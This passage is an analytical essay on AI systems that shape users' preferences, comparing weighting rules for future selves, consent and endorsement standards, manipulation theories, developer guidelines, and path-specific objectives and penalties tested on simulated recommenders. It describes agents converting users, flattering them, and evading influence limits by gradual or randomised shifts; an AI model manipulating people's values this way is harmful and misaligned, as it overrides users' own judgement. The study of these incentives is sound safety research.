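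Suppose a woman in an oppressive society has one past, one present and one future self. If she works for reform, all three score the result at 5. If she learns to approve of the oppression, her past and present selves score it at 2 and her future self scores it at 12, for an average of 5.33. If the choice with the higher average is right, she should learn to approve. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection and finds such a conclusion intolerable.

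One proposal is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the person's present ones. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to keep the money for his children. The more strongly his retired self wants to keep the money, the less weight that self gets, so Fernando can still commit it to charity.

Pettigrew writes about people who choose for themselves, and he leaves them freedom over how much weight to give each of their selves. That freedom becomes a problem when somebody else chooses, because a chooser with a stake in the outcome can pick weights that favour the outcome they want. His argument for averaging also assumes a fixed group of selves whose preferences the average should stay close to, but when an AI agent can influence a person's preferences, the agent's choice determines which selves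 are in the group.

These two points are not Pettigrew's, and neither is the following test of possible repairs. It uses Ruth, whose companion app can affect what she values. If the app leaves her values alone, her present and later selves both score her life at 4. The app has three ways to change her:

- It can make her easy to please, at a cost. Her present self scores the resulting life at 3 and her later self scores it at 10.
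- It can make her easy to please at no cost by her present values, so the scores are 4 and 10.
- It can talk her into a life that she longs for but will hate, as Derek hated being a poet. The scores are 6 and −5.

The table shows what each rule recommends, with the score for changing her in brackets. Leaving her alone always scores 4.

| Rule | Easy to please, at a cost | Easy to please, at no cost | A life she will hate |
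|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Change her (6.5) | Change her (7) | Leave her (0.5) |
| Fixed weights, 0.9 on the present self | Leave her (3.7) | Change her (4.6) | Change her (4.9) |
| Less weight for distant values | Leave her (3.78) | Change her (4.75) | Change her (5.15) |
| Only selves that would exist anyway | Leave her (3) | Either (4) | Change her (6) |
| Present self has a veto, then equal weights | Leave her (vetoed) | Change her (7) | Leave her (0.5) |

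**Fixed weights** only determine how much a later self must gain to outweigh a loss to the present self. With a weight of 0.9 on the present self, the app should still make Ruth easy to please, despite the loss to her present self, if it can get her later score above 13. Capping scores at 10 would prevent this, but giving every self the same maximum brings back the problem of the person with the dark imagination. A low weight on the future also harms people whose values never change. It would have Ruth accept a loss of 8 later for a gain of 1 today.

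The number of selves matters too. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that it is the same in every state, and doesn't say how to count them. If each later self has a tenth of the present self's weight, it takes two contented later selves to justify the loss to Ruth, giving a weighted average of 4.17.

Pettigrew himself proposes **less weight for distant values**. He gives no formula, so the table assigns the later self 1/(1 + d) times the present self's weight, where d is the gap between their two scores. This stops the app from changing Ruth in one large step that makes her worse off, but the app can still change her gradually. A small change that her present self scores at 3.9 and her next self scores at 5 has a weighted average of 4.25, so it passes. The next self then becomes the present one, and after six such steps she scores her life at 10.

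The formula also gives little weight to the self who hates her life, because her values are so distant. And it can count against changes that people want. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness but would like to value it slightly less. The formula gives less weight to the self he hopes to become because that self has different values.

**Counting only selves that would exist anyway** removes any reward for creating a contented self, much as the natural shifts reward does. But it also removes any penalty for creating a miserable one, which is why an agent following this rule sends Ruth into a life she will hate. A designer could count the misery of new selves and ignore their happiness, but would have to know which scores count as misery, and so where zero lies on the scale of someone who doesn't exist yet.

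**A veto for the present self** does best in the table. Unlike ParetoUD, it gives no veto to selves who may never exist, and the sum still protects the later self from a life she would hate. It doesn't protect Ruth when she is indifferent, because the choice then depends on the sum, which is higher for the contented self. She could object to becoming easy to please, which would lower her present score below 4, but only if she has thought about it and understands what she would become. Paul's argument suggests that sometimes she can't understand this. Once the app has changed her, the veto passes to the new Ruth, who may not object to the next change.

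The veto can also block changes that people would be glad of. A woman who slightly prefers to stay childless might score parenthood at 3 now and at 10 once she has a child she loves. Ruth's scores are the same when the app makes her easy to please at a cost, so every rule in the table treats the two women alike.

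## Which ways of changing a person's preferences are acceptable?

Scores alone can't distinguish Ruth's case from that of the woman who would come to love her child. Nor can they distinguish Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise, from Bob, whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would welcome one change in each pair and object to the other, so a standard for acceptable change has to use other facts.

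### What the model omits

Carroll and colleagues claim more generally that the structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify the right way for an agent to behave, even if there is exactly one. Suppose the trainer should serve energised Diana and the recommender should serve unconverted Bob, and that a single agent starts at random in either Diana's living room or Bob's feed. Any objective that uses only the structure the two cases share will get one of them wrong.

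The argument starts from the intuition that Diana's nudges are fine, but Carroll and colleagues aren't sure they are. They judge converting Bob undesirable, nudging Diana hard to assess, and leaving her on the couch roughly acceptable. She may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered. This doubt doesn't undermine the claim, which requires only that converting Bob and nudging Diana could deserve different answers.

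One could also object that the description is incomplete, and that anything that matters to Diana should show up in her scores. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to get people to express all of this as numbers, and that reward learning could easily return similar numbers for situations that we judge in opposite ways. A designer can add the missing facts to a single example by hand, but this isn't practical for a social media feed, where any item might move the user towards a hobby, a holiday destination or a political party.

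In a DR-MDP, only the agent has actions. If Diana mutes the trainer or Bob closes the app, the model can represent this only as part of the transition function, as something that happens to the agent. The story also leaves out whether Diana asked for the nudges the day before, because it begins with her already on the couch.

### Agreement in advance

Suppose Diana installed the trainer on Sunday, when she was rested, and told it to nudge her on weekday evenings even if she complained. Bob never asked the recommender to influence him. If a change is acceptable only when the person agreed to it beforehand, the trainer may nudge Diana, but the recommender may not try to change Bob's preferences.

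Diana's request expresses a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. A DR-MDP can't represent such a preference directly, because its reward functions score only what happens in the world, not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting them score that change as well.

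But later rewards can outweigh a low score. Suppose unconverted Bob gives becoming a believer −1,000, in addition to the −100 he gives the first video. Under real-time reward, converting him over 14 steps earns −1,100 + 13 × 100 = 200, and doing nothing earns 140, so the system still converts him. A rule that forbids the change would protect him over any number of steps. This is a good reason to treat meta-preferences as limits on what the agent may do, as Kanwal and Tran do, rather than as another term in a sum.

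One problem with advance agreement is that the person may not understand what they are agreeing to. Bob might click yes when a feed offers to show him what the newspapers are hiding. He has agreed to see some videos, but not to become someone who believes them. Even a person who knows a change is coming may be unable to imagine life after it, as Paul argued about parenthood.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) studies what happens when people talk to AI-generated versions of their future selves. People engaged more with a decision when they were shown a future for each option, and this didn't push them toward any of the options. The paper recommends telling users that each avatar is one possible future, not a prediction, and letting them correct an avatar that feels wrong. However, a simulated future self can also influence people, and a company that wanted someone's consent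 would have a reason to show them a happy one.

Requiring agreement would also rule out many ordinary influences, since hardly anyone asks to be changed by a novel or a friend. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a case between asking for a change and being changed without asking. An aspirant works towards a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. For example, someone who is bored by classical music but suspects that she is missing something may spend months listening to it attentively. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", because they rest on a partial grasp of a value that she will fully understand only later.

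On this view, the person can guide the change throughout without ever approving a clear description of the result. An assistant could support an aspirant by helping with the step she is already trying to take. This describes Diana if she has been trying to become someone who exercises and finds the evenings hard. It describes her less well if, after a year, she exercises only when the trainer tells her to, because the trainer has taken over the effort that made the change hers. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for human-like AI systems, calls it "substitution" when, through long use, a system gradually takes on functions that belonged to the user.

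### Endorsement afterwards

Another proposal is to ask people whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This works badly for the cases it most needs to separate, such as energised Diana and converted Bob, because both would approve. Like final reward, it lets an agent earn approval by changing the person. *Situating Vulnerability* observes that users of ordinary products who have gradually handed their judgement over to a system may be entirely satisfied, so their satisfaction is no evidence that their decisions are their own.

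The developers could ask Bob a more demanding question than whether he likes his new outlook. They could explain that he came to have it because the system showed him videos that believers watch more of, and then ask how he feels about that. They could tell Diana that the trainer buzzed because she had asked it to and because exercise usually lifts her mood. Diana probably wouldn't mind. Bob might be angry about how the system treated him, even if he kept his new beliefs, and his anger would be strong evidence against the method.

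If a person objects afterwards to a change in his preferences, that is much stronger evidence against the change than his not minding would be in its favour. A committed believer, for example, might be grateful to the algorithm that convinced him. Asking people afterwards whether they endorse a change is therefore more useful for detecting bad changes than for confirming good ones.

Some researchers compare the change with the person's authentic values instead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations with AI models, defines "value judgment distortion" as the AI changing what users think is right or wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values. The definition includes confident moral verdicts that the user adopts uncritically. A reader can roughly identify uncritical agreement from a transcript, but not the person's authentic values. After months of conversations,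 the user may not be able to report those values either.

Philosophers also disagree about whether inauthenticity matters in itself. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, worry about changes that people don't notice and that alienate them from their own identity. They think the risk is greater outside the West, because language models tend to reflect American values. Aboodi replies that such shifts are a problem only when manipulation causes them, and that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

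The first part of Aboodi's reply seems too quick when applied to AI. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested were instructed not to argue for any value, but people's reported priorities still shifted temporarily. If such a shift became permanent, it might not involve manipulation, but the people affected could still reasonably object that nobody had asked them.

### Judging how the change came about

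*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that developers should ensure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Nora Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do, to describe how a change happens, not whether the resulting values are good. Judging the new values on their merits would require using either the old values or the new ones as the standard, and the choice between them is what is in dispute.

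Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz is worth appreciating and spends several weeks listening carefully. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. A third keeps getting jazz videos from a recommender and is obsessed within weeks. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why the cult seems worse.

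Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. The jazz recommender falls in between. It forced nothing on its user, but he hadn't been looking for jazz, and a company's commercial interests shaped what he saw. By this standard, Diana's trainer is acceptable if she can easily switch it off. Bob's recommender looks worse than the jazz recommender because Bob would have objected to the result at the start.

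Alice's request is a problem for this standard. She asked her assistant to refuse future orders for unhealthy food so that she couldn't redirect it later. People also enter treatment programmes after agreeing not to leave early. If such arrangements are acceptable, being in control must include being able to give up some control for a time, which raises all the questions about advance agreement again.

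#### Openness, truth and reasons

Philosophers who write about manipulation ask instead what makes influence objectionable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing rather than another. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, make it clear that he will sulk if she refuses, play on something she fears about the alternative, or keep nagging her.

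Being open about one's influence doesn't make it acceptable. Tonya would notice the sulking and the nagging, but they would still be unacceptable. Similarly, a trainer that buzzes Diana every ten minutes is nagging her, however transparent its settings page is. *Situating Vulnerability* also concludes that disclosure alone can't protect users.

Saying only true things is not enough either. Someone can use sound arguments to lead a person to a correct conclusion and still manipulate them by leaving out information the person would have wanted to consider. An assistant could also make Charlie anxious about his water intake just by telling him accurate facts about dehydration every hour.

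A stricter condition, that the influence must work through the person's reasoning, would still allow some manipulation. For example, a politician with no interest in religion can fill his speeches with biblical phrases so that religious voters conclude that he is like them. This works because they draw a sensible inference from what they hear.

The condition also excludes too much. Diana gets no new argument when her phone buzzes, and her mood improves because she has been running, not because anyone has persuaded her. Many good habits form this way. Kanwal and Tran point out that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habituation, and that public health campaigns deliberately try to change what smokers want. It seems odd to demand reasons from a system that gets someone to exercise, even though it seems reasonable to demand them from one that affects her politics.

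*Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples defeat attempts to define manipulation as hidden influence, as subverting autonomy or as bypassing rationality. It says the most influential remaining account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper argues that this account fails too. The account is also hard to apply to recommender systems, which needn't have any opinion about how people ought to think.

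The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This definition suits AI systems better than ones that require an intention to trick someone. Bob's recommender picks videos that raise its score, regardless of whether they give him any reason to believe their claims.

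Diana's trainer could fail the same test. If its developers trained it to maximise the number of workouts, it would send whatever message got her to exercise, whether or not exercise was good for her that day. A trainer built around her health might send identical messages on most evenings, so an observer would need to know the training objective to tell the two apart.

#### Whether the change can be undone

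Requiring changes to be reversible would let people recover from mistakes, but it wouldn't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since both changes wear off equally quickly. It would also rule out some of the best changes, such as learning to read, because they are permanent.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster treats the reversal of a preference as a warning sign. The title refers to the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this kind of adaptation, which happens without the person's awareness, from deliberately shaping one's own character. He suggests that an adapted preference will tend to reverse if the lost option returns, while one based on experience will not. If Ruth prefers her companion app only because her friends have stopped calling, she may lose interest in it when they start calling again.

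Elster's test concerns where a preference came from, and requiring reversibility is meant to protect against error, so the two ideas are compatible. But turning off the agent isn't enough to reverse its influence. The changes in moral ratings that Teng and colleagues measured were still there two weeks after a single conversation. To undo a change like that, a developer might have to influence the person again.

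*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines several of these standards. It proposes that systems with more power over what people want should meet stronger requirements for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and the chance to contest what they do. The paper also asks for measures of well-being that don't depend on users' choices. Combining standards is more promising than relying on any single one, because they fail in different cases. For example, people may later approve of a system that concealed its methods, but that system would still fail a disclosure requirement. The combination doesn't resolve conflicts between the standards, such as the one between reversibility and advance agreement in Alice's case.

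### The constraints of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran have gone furthest in expressing such a combination mathematically. Their agent maximises well-being within limits they call meta-preferences. These limits apply to a whole trajectory τ, which includes the person's preferences θₜ and beliefs bₜ at every step from 0 to T. Designers set the limits, so they may not match what a particular user wants.

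**Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values:

Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how much these layers disagree about what to do in situation sₜ, γ discounts later conflict, and ε_coh is the amount of conflict designers tolerate.

**Reflective endorsement** limits regret at the end:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is high if the person, judging by the final preferences θ_T, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened.

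**Bounded influence** compares the person's average preferences under the agent's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Here d is a measure of distance, B is the total budget and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any step.

**Epistemic integrity** requires that error in any belief that shapes preferences does not grow, on average, from one step to the next:

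E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

It covers factual error only, not moral disagreement.

The last constraint, **empowerment under uncertainty**, has no formula. The agent should keep options open, including the person's ability to develop new beliefs and preferences.

Because reflective endorsement uses only θ_T, it has the same problem as asking people afterwards. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a window of time instead. That would help only if the window began before Bob's conversion, since he approves at every later step. So the other constraints have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran don't test whether they can, but some simple cases suggest an answer.

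Requiring inner coherence can make matters worse. Suppose each step of conflict between Bob's layers adds 0.5 to a total, with no discount for later steps, and the tolerance is 2. If the system converts him completely within two steps, the total is 1 and the policy passes. If it only half convinces him, so that the conflict lasts ten steps, the total is 5 and the policy fails. The constraint therefore favours the more thorough conversion. An agent could also resolve a smoker's inner conflict by ending either his craving or his wish to quit. Kanwal and Tran would clearly want the former, since they describe bringing everyday goals into line with deeper commitments. But the measures of disagreement they suggest are symmetric, so they don't show which layer changed.

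Empowerment has a similar weakness. It matters most when the agent is uncertain about the person, but Bob is very easy to predict once he has been thoroughly converted. An agent can therefore remove its own reason for caution by making a person predictable.

Bounded influence protects Bob whatever he thinks at the end, provided that the baseline and the budget are suitable. However, Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline at one moment, so capping it does not limit the speed of change, although Kanwal and Tran say it does. The formula permits a sudden jump to the cap as well as a slow drift.

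The formula also compares only averages, so it can miss influence. For example, a person's political views might be scored from −1 to 1 and stay at 0 under the baseline. If an agent tosses a coin to decide which extreme to push the person to, the average is still 0 and the formula measures no influence. Comparing the full distributions of outcomes would fix this.

Adding up the gaps also means that a small but lasting change can use up the whole budget. With a budget of 5, a permanent shift of 0.1 does so in 50 steps, even if the shift is a child's growing love of books. A shift of 1 that lasts for five steps uses the same amount.

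Epistemic integrity helps Bob but doesn't cover changes that don't pass through factual beliefs, such as Ruth's growing taste for company that asks nothing of her. It also allows the barrage of accurate facts that made Charlie anxious, because his beliefs about dehydration may have become more accurate. The constraints on influence and factual error therefore only partly solve the endpoint problem, mostly for changes that are large or rest on falsehoods. They give little protection against a small, pleasant change that involves no factual mistake.

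### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that the problem starts with representing what people care about as preferences. A preference ranking can show that someone puts career above family, but not whether this comes from ambition or pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to fix this by using only fully informed preferences, excluding choices made under addiction, or adding meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each fix depends on a judgement from outside the ranking, such as what counts as full information. The tolerance levels and the baseline in Constructive Alignment also depend on outside judgements.

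They propose "thick models of value", which represent values together with their structure and the reasons behind them. In one version, a value is a criterion that people use in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else. When a user says she wants to be healthy, an assistant using this model would find out what she cares about, which might be vitality and enjoying physical activity rather than better medical test results. Diana's trainer could use such a model to notice that she had begun exercising to keep up a streak on her phone and had stopped enjoying it.

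Under their approach, a change of values can also count as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in an old one, or reconciles two values that conflict. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Looking for such improvements is more informative than asking whether the person approves, because it identifies the problem that the new value fixes. But converted Bob would say that his new outlook corrects an omission too, because his old one lacked a healthy distrust of official sources.

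One way around this is to ask other people. Edelman and colleagues describe a process called moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began with "don't do it" came to talk about giving her the chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and these judgments form a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

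Under this process, Bob's approval alone couldn't justify his conversion, because people the system hadn't converted would also judge it. This safeguard would fail if the same system had influenced most of the judges. The process also gives the majority some authority over what counts as growth, which would have been bad for many moral reformers. The 89% figure shows that people accepted the procedure, not that it can recognise manipulation. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and list telling real moral help from subtle manipulation among their open questions.

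### What developers tell their models

AI companies have to act before this debate is settled, and some have published guidelines that take positions on it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while encouraging them to have other sources. The constitution also warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms their long-term ones.

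On manipulation, it sets a standard for how Claude influences people. Claude should influence beliefs through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the model's own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

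These rules correspond fairly closely to the philosophical candidates, and they have trouble with the same cases:

| Guideline | Closest standard | A hard case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance that the person would endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | Endorsement | Ruth, if she has come to approve of seeing less of her friends |
| Influence through evidence, argument and relevant emotion (Anthropic) | Engagement with reasons | Diana, whose nudges contain no new reason |
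| No influence that the model wouldn't disclose (Anthropic) | Openness | Nagging, which hides nothing |
| No concealment or selective emphasis (OpenAI) | Openness and true information | Charlie, if he gets every relevant fact every hour |
| Support for real-world ties (OpenAI) | A limit on one kind of influence | Someone who has good reasons to prefer solitude |

Unlike the others, the rule about real-world ties protects something specific in a person's life. Under it, a companion app would have to encourage Ruth to see her friends even if she had come to approve of her isolation. This makes the rule harder for a system to evade by changing her preferences, but also more paternalistic.

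Edelman and colleagues class the Model Spec, along with Anthropic's earlier method of training models on written principles, as "values-as-text". They object that such documents don't define how their principles relate to each other. If a student asks for answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas, and the instruction to be helpful doesn't specify which. This criticism is fair for short lists of principles but less convincing against the 2026 constitution, which explains why someone who wants finished code should be treated differently from someone who wants to learn.

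A model that follows the constitution still has to predict what a person would endorse on reflection, usually from one conversation and whatever it remembers of earlier ones. The model has barely influenced a new user, but if a person has talked to it every day for a year, it may have helped form the views they would rely on when reflecting.

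## Can an agent be designed so that it does not try to change preferences?

The companies' guidelines rely on a model to judge its own influence in each conversation. Farquhar and colleagues try to reduce the need for that judgement by training an agent on an objective that does not reward it for gains from changing what people want.

### Delicate states

In the paper's diagram, a delicate state is both **subtle**, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and **manipulable**, meaning it is easy to harm on purpose. Political views may be subtle because no ranking of better and worse is defensible, or because designers have a ranking in mind but don't trust themselves to write it down. A market price can be subtle for a legal reason, because deliberately moving it may count as market manipulation even if designers could clearly define the reward for it.

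Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also **stable**, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many conflicting influences.

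### How a path-specific objective works

At each decision, the designers choose a default action, ā, and assume some policy π for the agent's later actions. They predict how the delicate state Z would evolve after the default action, and call this prediction Z_ā. They then score each action a that the agent could really take. The action has its usual effects on everything else, but the delicate state follows the course predicted for the default:

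PSO(a) = U(a, Z_ā, π, ε)

Here U is total utility and ε is random noise. The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, which is the same for every a and so doesn't affect which action is best.

Suppose Ruth's companion app can spend the evening flattering her or playing chess with her. Flattery earns the app a reward of 3 directly and another 5 later, because she develops a taste for it. Chess earns 4 directly and doesn't change her tastes. The default action is a plain greeting, which doesn't change them either.

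| Action | Direct gain | Gain from shifting her tastes | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flatter her | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B: play chess | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary agent flatters Ruth, while a path-specific agent plays chess. The path-specific agent may accurately predict that flattery would change her preferences, but it leaves out the reward from that change when it scores flattery.

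Proposition 1 in the paper states this in terms of the diagram. Normally, arrows run into each delicate state from the previous action and the previous ordinary state. The path-specific objective amounts to deleting both sets of arrows from the current step onwards. No directed path then leads from the action to any delicate state, so by the path criterion there is no control incentive on any delicate state. Deleting only the arrows from actions wouldn't be enough, because the app could still influence Ruth's tastes indirectly, for instance by filling her calendar so that she sees less of her friends. The arrows out of the delicate states stay, so the app still has a reason to cater to the tastes she has.

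The effects that the deleted arrows represent still exist in the world. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive, for instance by restricting what a system can affect, from hiding it by optimising with a causal model that the designers know is inaccurate. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive, so it can come back. For example, if the developers trained several versions of Ruth's app this way and then released whichever got the highest ratings after three months, they would be selecting for flattery again.

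Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river to get past. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score every action as if the person stayed on the path, the short way earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

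When the agent is also given a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and then it takes the short way. So the agent responds to changes it didn't aim for. If a neighbour gets Ruth interested in gardening, her app can start talking about gardening. But the app will take advantage just as readily of a change in Ruth caused by its own blunder.

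### Choosing the default

The designers have to decide what would have happened to Ruth's tastes otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

| Default | What the score assumes about later preferences | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | They evolve as they would under a policy the designers trust | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | They follow a rule for how such preferences usually evolve | The designers know how they change naturally |
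| Fixed state | They stay as they are | They change little over the period |

Several earlier designs are special cases. Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline, and the recommender that maximises predicted clicks from a user's original opinions uses a fixed state. With any default, if the predicted preferences depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, the agent again has an incentive to control them.

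As with Alice's silent baseline, the choice can determine what the agent does. Suppose Ruth would become lonelier if the app said nothing for a month. Flattery would then earn 5 directly instead of 3, while chess would still earn 4. An app with silence as its default scores flattery as if she were already that lonely, so it flatters her tonight. An app that holds her present tastes fixed plays chess, because flattery earns only 3 under those tastes.

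A fixed state, like the design that froze Alice's first preference, goes out of date when people's tastes change by themselves. Updating the model would fix this, but the updated model would also include any tastes that the recommender had produced. To tell the two kinds of change apart, designers would have to know how preferences shift naturally, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as unresolved. They add that most recommenders based on reinforcement learning don't model preferences explicitly, so there is often nothing to hold fixed.

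### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults on the toy news site of Krueger and colleagues, where population-based training had made readers' interests drift faster. The site had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Twenty environments ran in parallel for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the best recommenders replaced the worst. Recommenders earned a reward of 1 for each click. The researchers treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, because they thought a site may fairly try to keep readers by serving them well.

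Only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy differed between versions. With the fixed state, the score was based on readers' original interests. With the policy baseline, it was based on the interests readers would have developed under random recommendations. With the state baseline, it was based on the assumption that each type of reader's interests shifted slightly towards their favourite topic at every step.

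Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty evolved, and they added less than 15% to training time.

Readers' interests still drifted. The simulated readers aren't stable, because they become more interested in anything they see, so even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender makes the drift worse by repeatedly showing them the same topics. The older remedy of moving recommenders between groups of readers had the same problem. It reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and caused more of it.

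The simulation shows fairly well that the method works as the mathematics implies, with little downside. It is weak evidence that the method would protect real people, because the designers of a real feed would have to estimate the interests that are given in the simulation.

### Penalising change instead

A penalty lowers the agent's score the further preferences move. In the recommender paper that represents preferences as vectors, Carroll and colleagues first train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, to predict how preferences would evolve under a recommender that has not been deployed. They then pick some "safe shifts", changes they trust enough not to flag, and penalise departures from them.

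They use two. The first is no change at all from the user's initial preferences, u₀, which they call very crude. The second is the natural shift. Ideally this would be how people's tastes would develop if they knew about everything available and had full control over their own development. Since nobody can collect data on such people, Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences users would develop under random recommendations, uₜʳⁿᵈ. The system then maximises

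E[r̂ₜ(uₜ) + ν₁ r̂ₜ(u₀) + ν₂ r̂ₜ(uₜʳⁿᵈ)]

where r̂ₜ measures how well the item that the user picks suits the preferences in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. An item therefore earns most if the user likes it now, would have liked it at the start and would have liked it after a spell of random recommendations.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, clustered around 130° at first. Near 80° and 270°, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The network learned from 7,500 interaction records, each ten steps long. In the main comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the three terms had equal weight:

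| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05.

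That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly that sum. Engagement also fell by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The test of the neural network is more useful. Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised and an unpenalised system only on the network's imitation of users, then tried both on the "real" simulated users. The penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimates put the two in the right order, but its estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true score. A company that relied on such a model before launch would have underestimated the problem.

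A penalty can also give the agent a reason to keep someone's tastes from changing. Users pick items by their current preferences, so their picks best match their initial preferences if those preferences haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues say that relying only on the initial-preferences measure would produce a system that actively keeps people static, which they don't want.

Suppose Ruth is getting interested in gardening. Judged by her present tastes, the app scores 4 for talking about gardening and 3 for steering her back to the subjects they used to discuss, which would end the new interest. If the app loses 2 points for any departure from her initial tastes, gardening scores only 2, so the app steers her back. If the penalty instead applies to departures from how her tastes would naturally change, the app talks about gardening, provided that the designers predicted this interest.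 If they didn't, because it came from a neighbour they knew nothing about, the app steers her back towards the tastes they forecast. A path-specific app holds her present tastes fixed, so it compares 4 with 3 and talks about gardening, and its score does not depend on whether the interest lasts.

Another option is to let the system plan for changes in taste and use them to reduce harm. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) tries this with film recommendations. In one test, on action films, the planning policy had a click probability of 0.81 and a harm probability of 0.055, compared with 0.49 and 0.16 for uniform recommendations. But somebody has to specify which content is harmful. Designers may be able to do that for graphic violence, but they can't do it for a subtle state such as political opinion.

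### Side effects and feedback loops

A path-specific agent can still change people's preferences as a side effect. If flattering Ruth earned 5 directly instead of 3, the app would choose it over chess even without credit for the shift in her tastes. If the app scored the next evening by her new tastes, flattery would earn even more, and the gap between flattery and chess would widen every night. Scoring every evening by her original tastes would keep the gap from growing, but it wouldn't stop the flattery and would bring back the problem of the outdated model.

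In a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post about an earlier version of the method, Koen Holtman gives an example in which an agent shows a user up to five links, one at a time, and the user leaves if they don't click one. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat link. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda link, but if they click it, they come to love pandas and click every panda link after that. Showing pandas therefore gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while showing cats gets about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change of opinion assumes a 40% chance for every panda link, so it expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas and shows cats.

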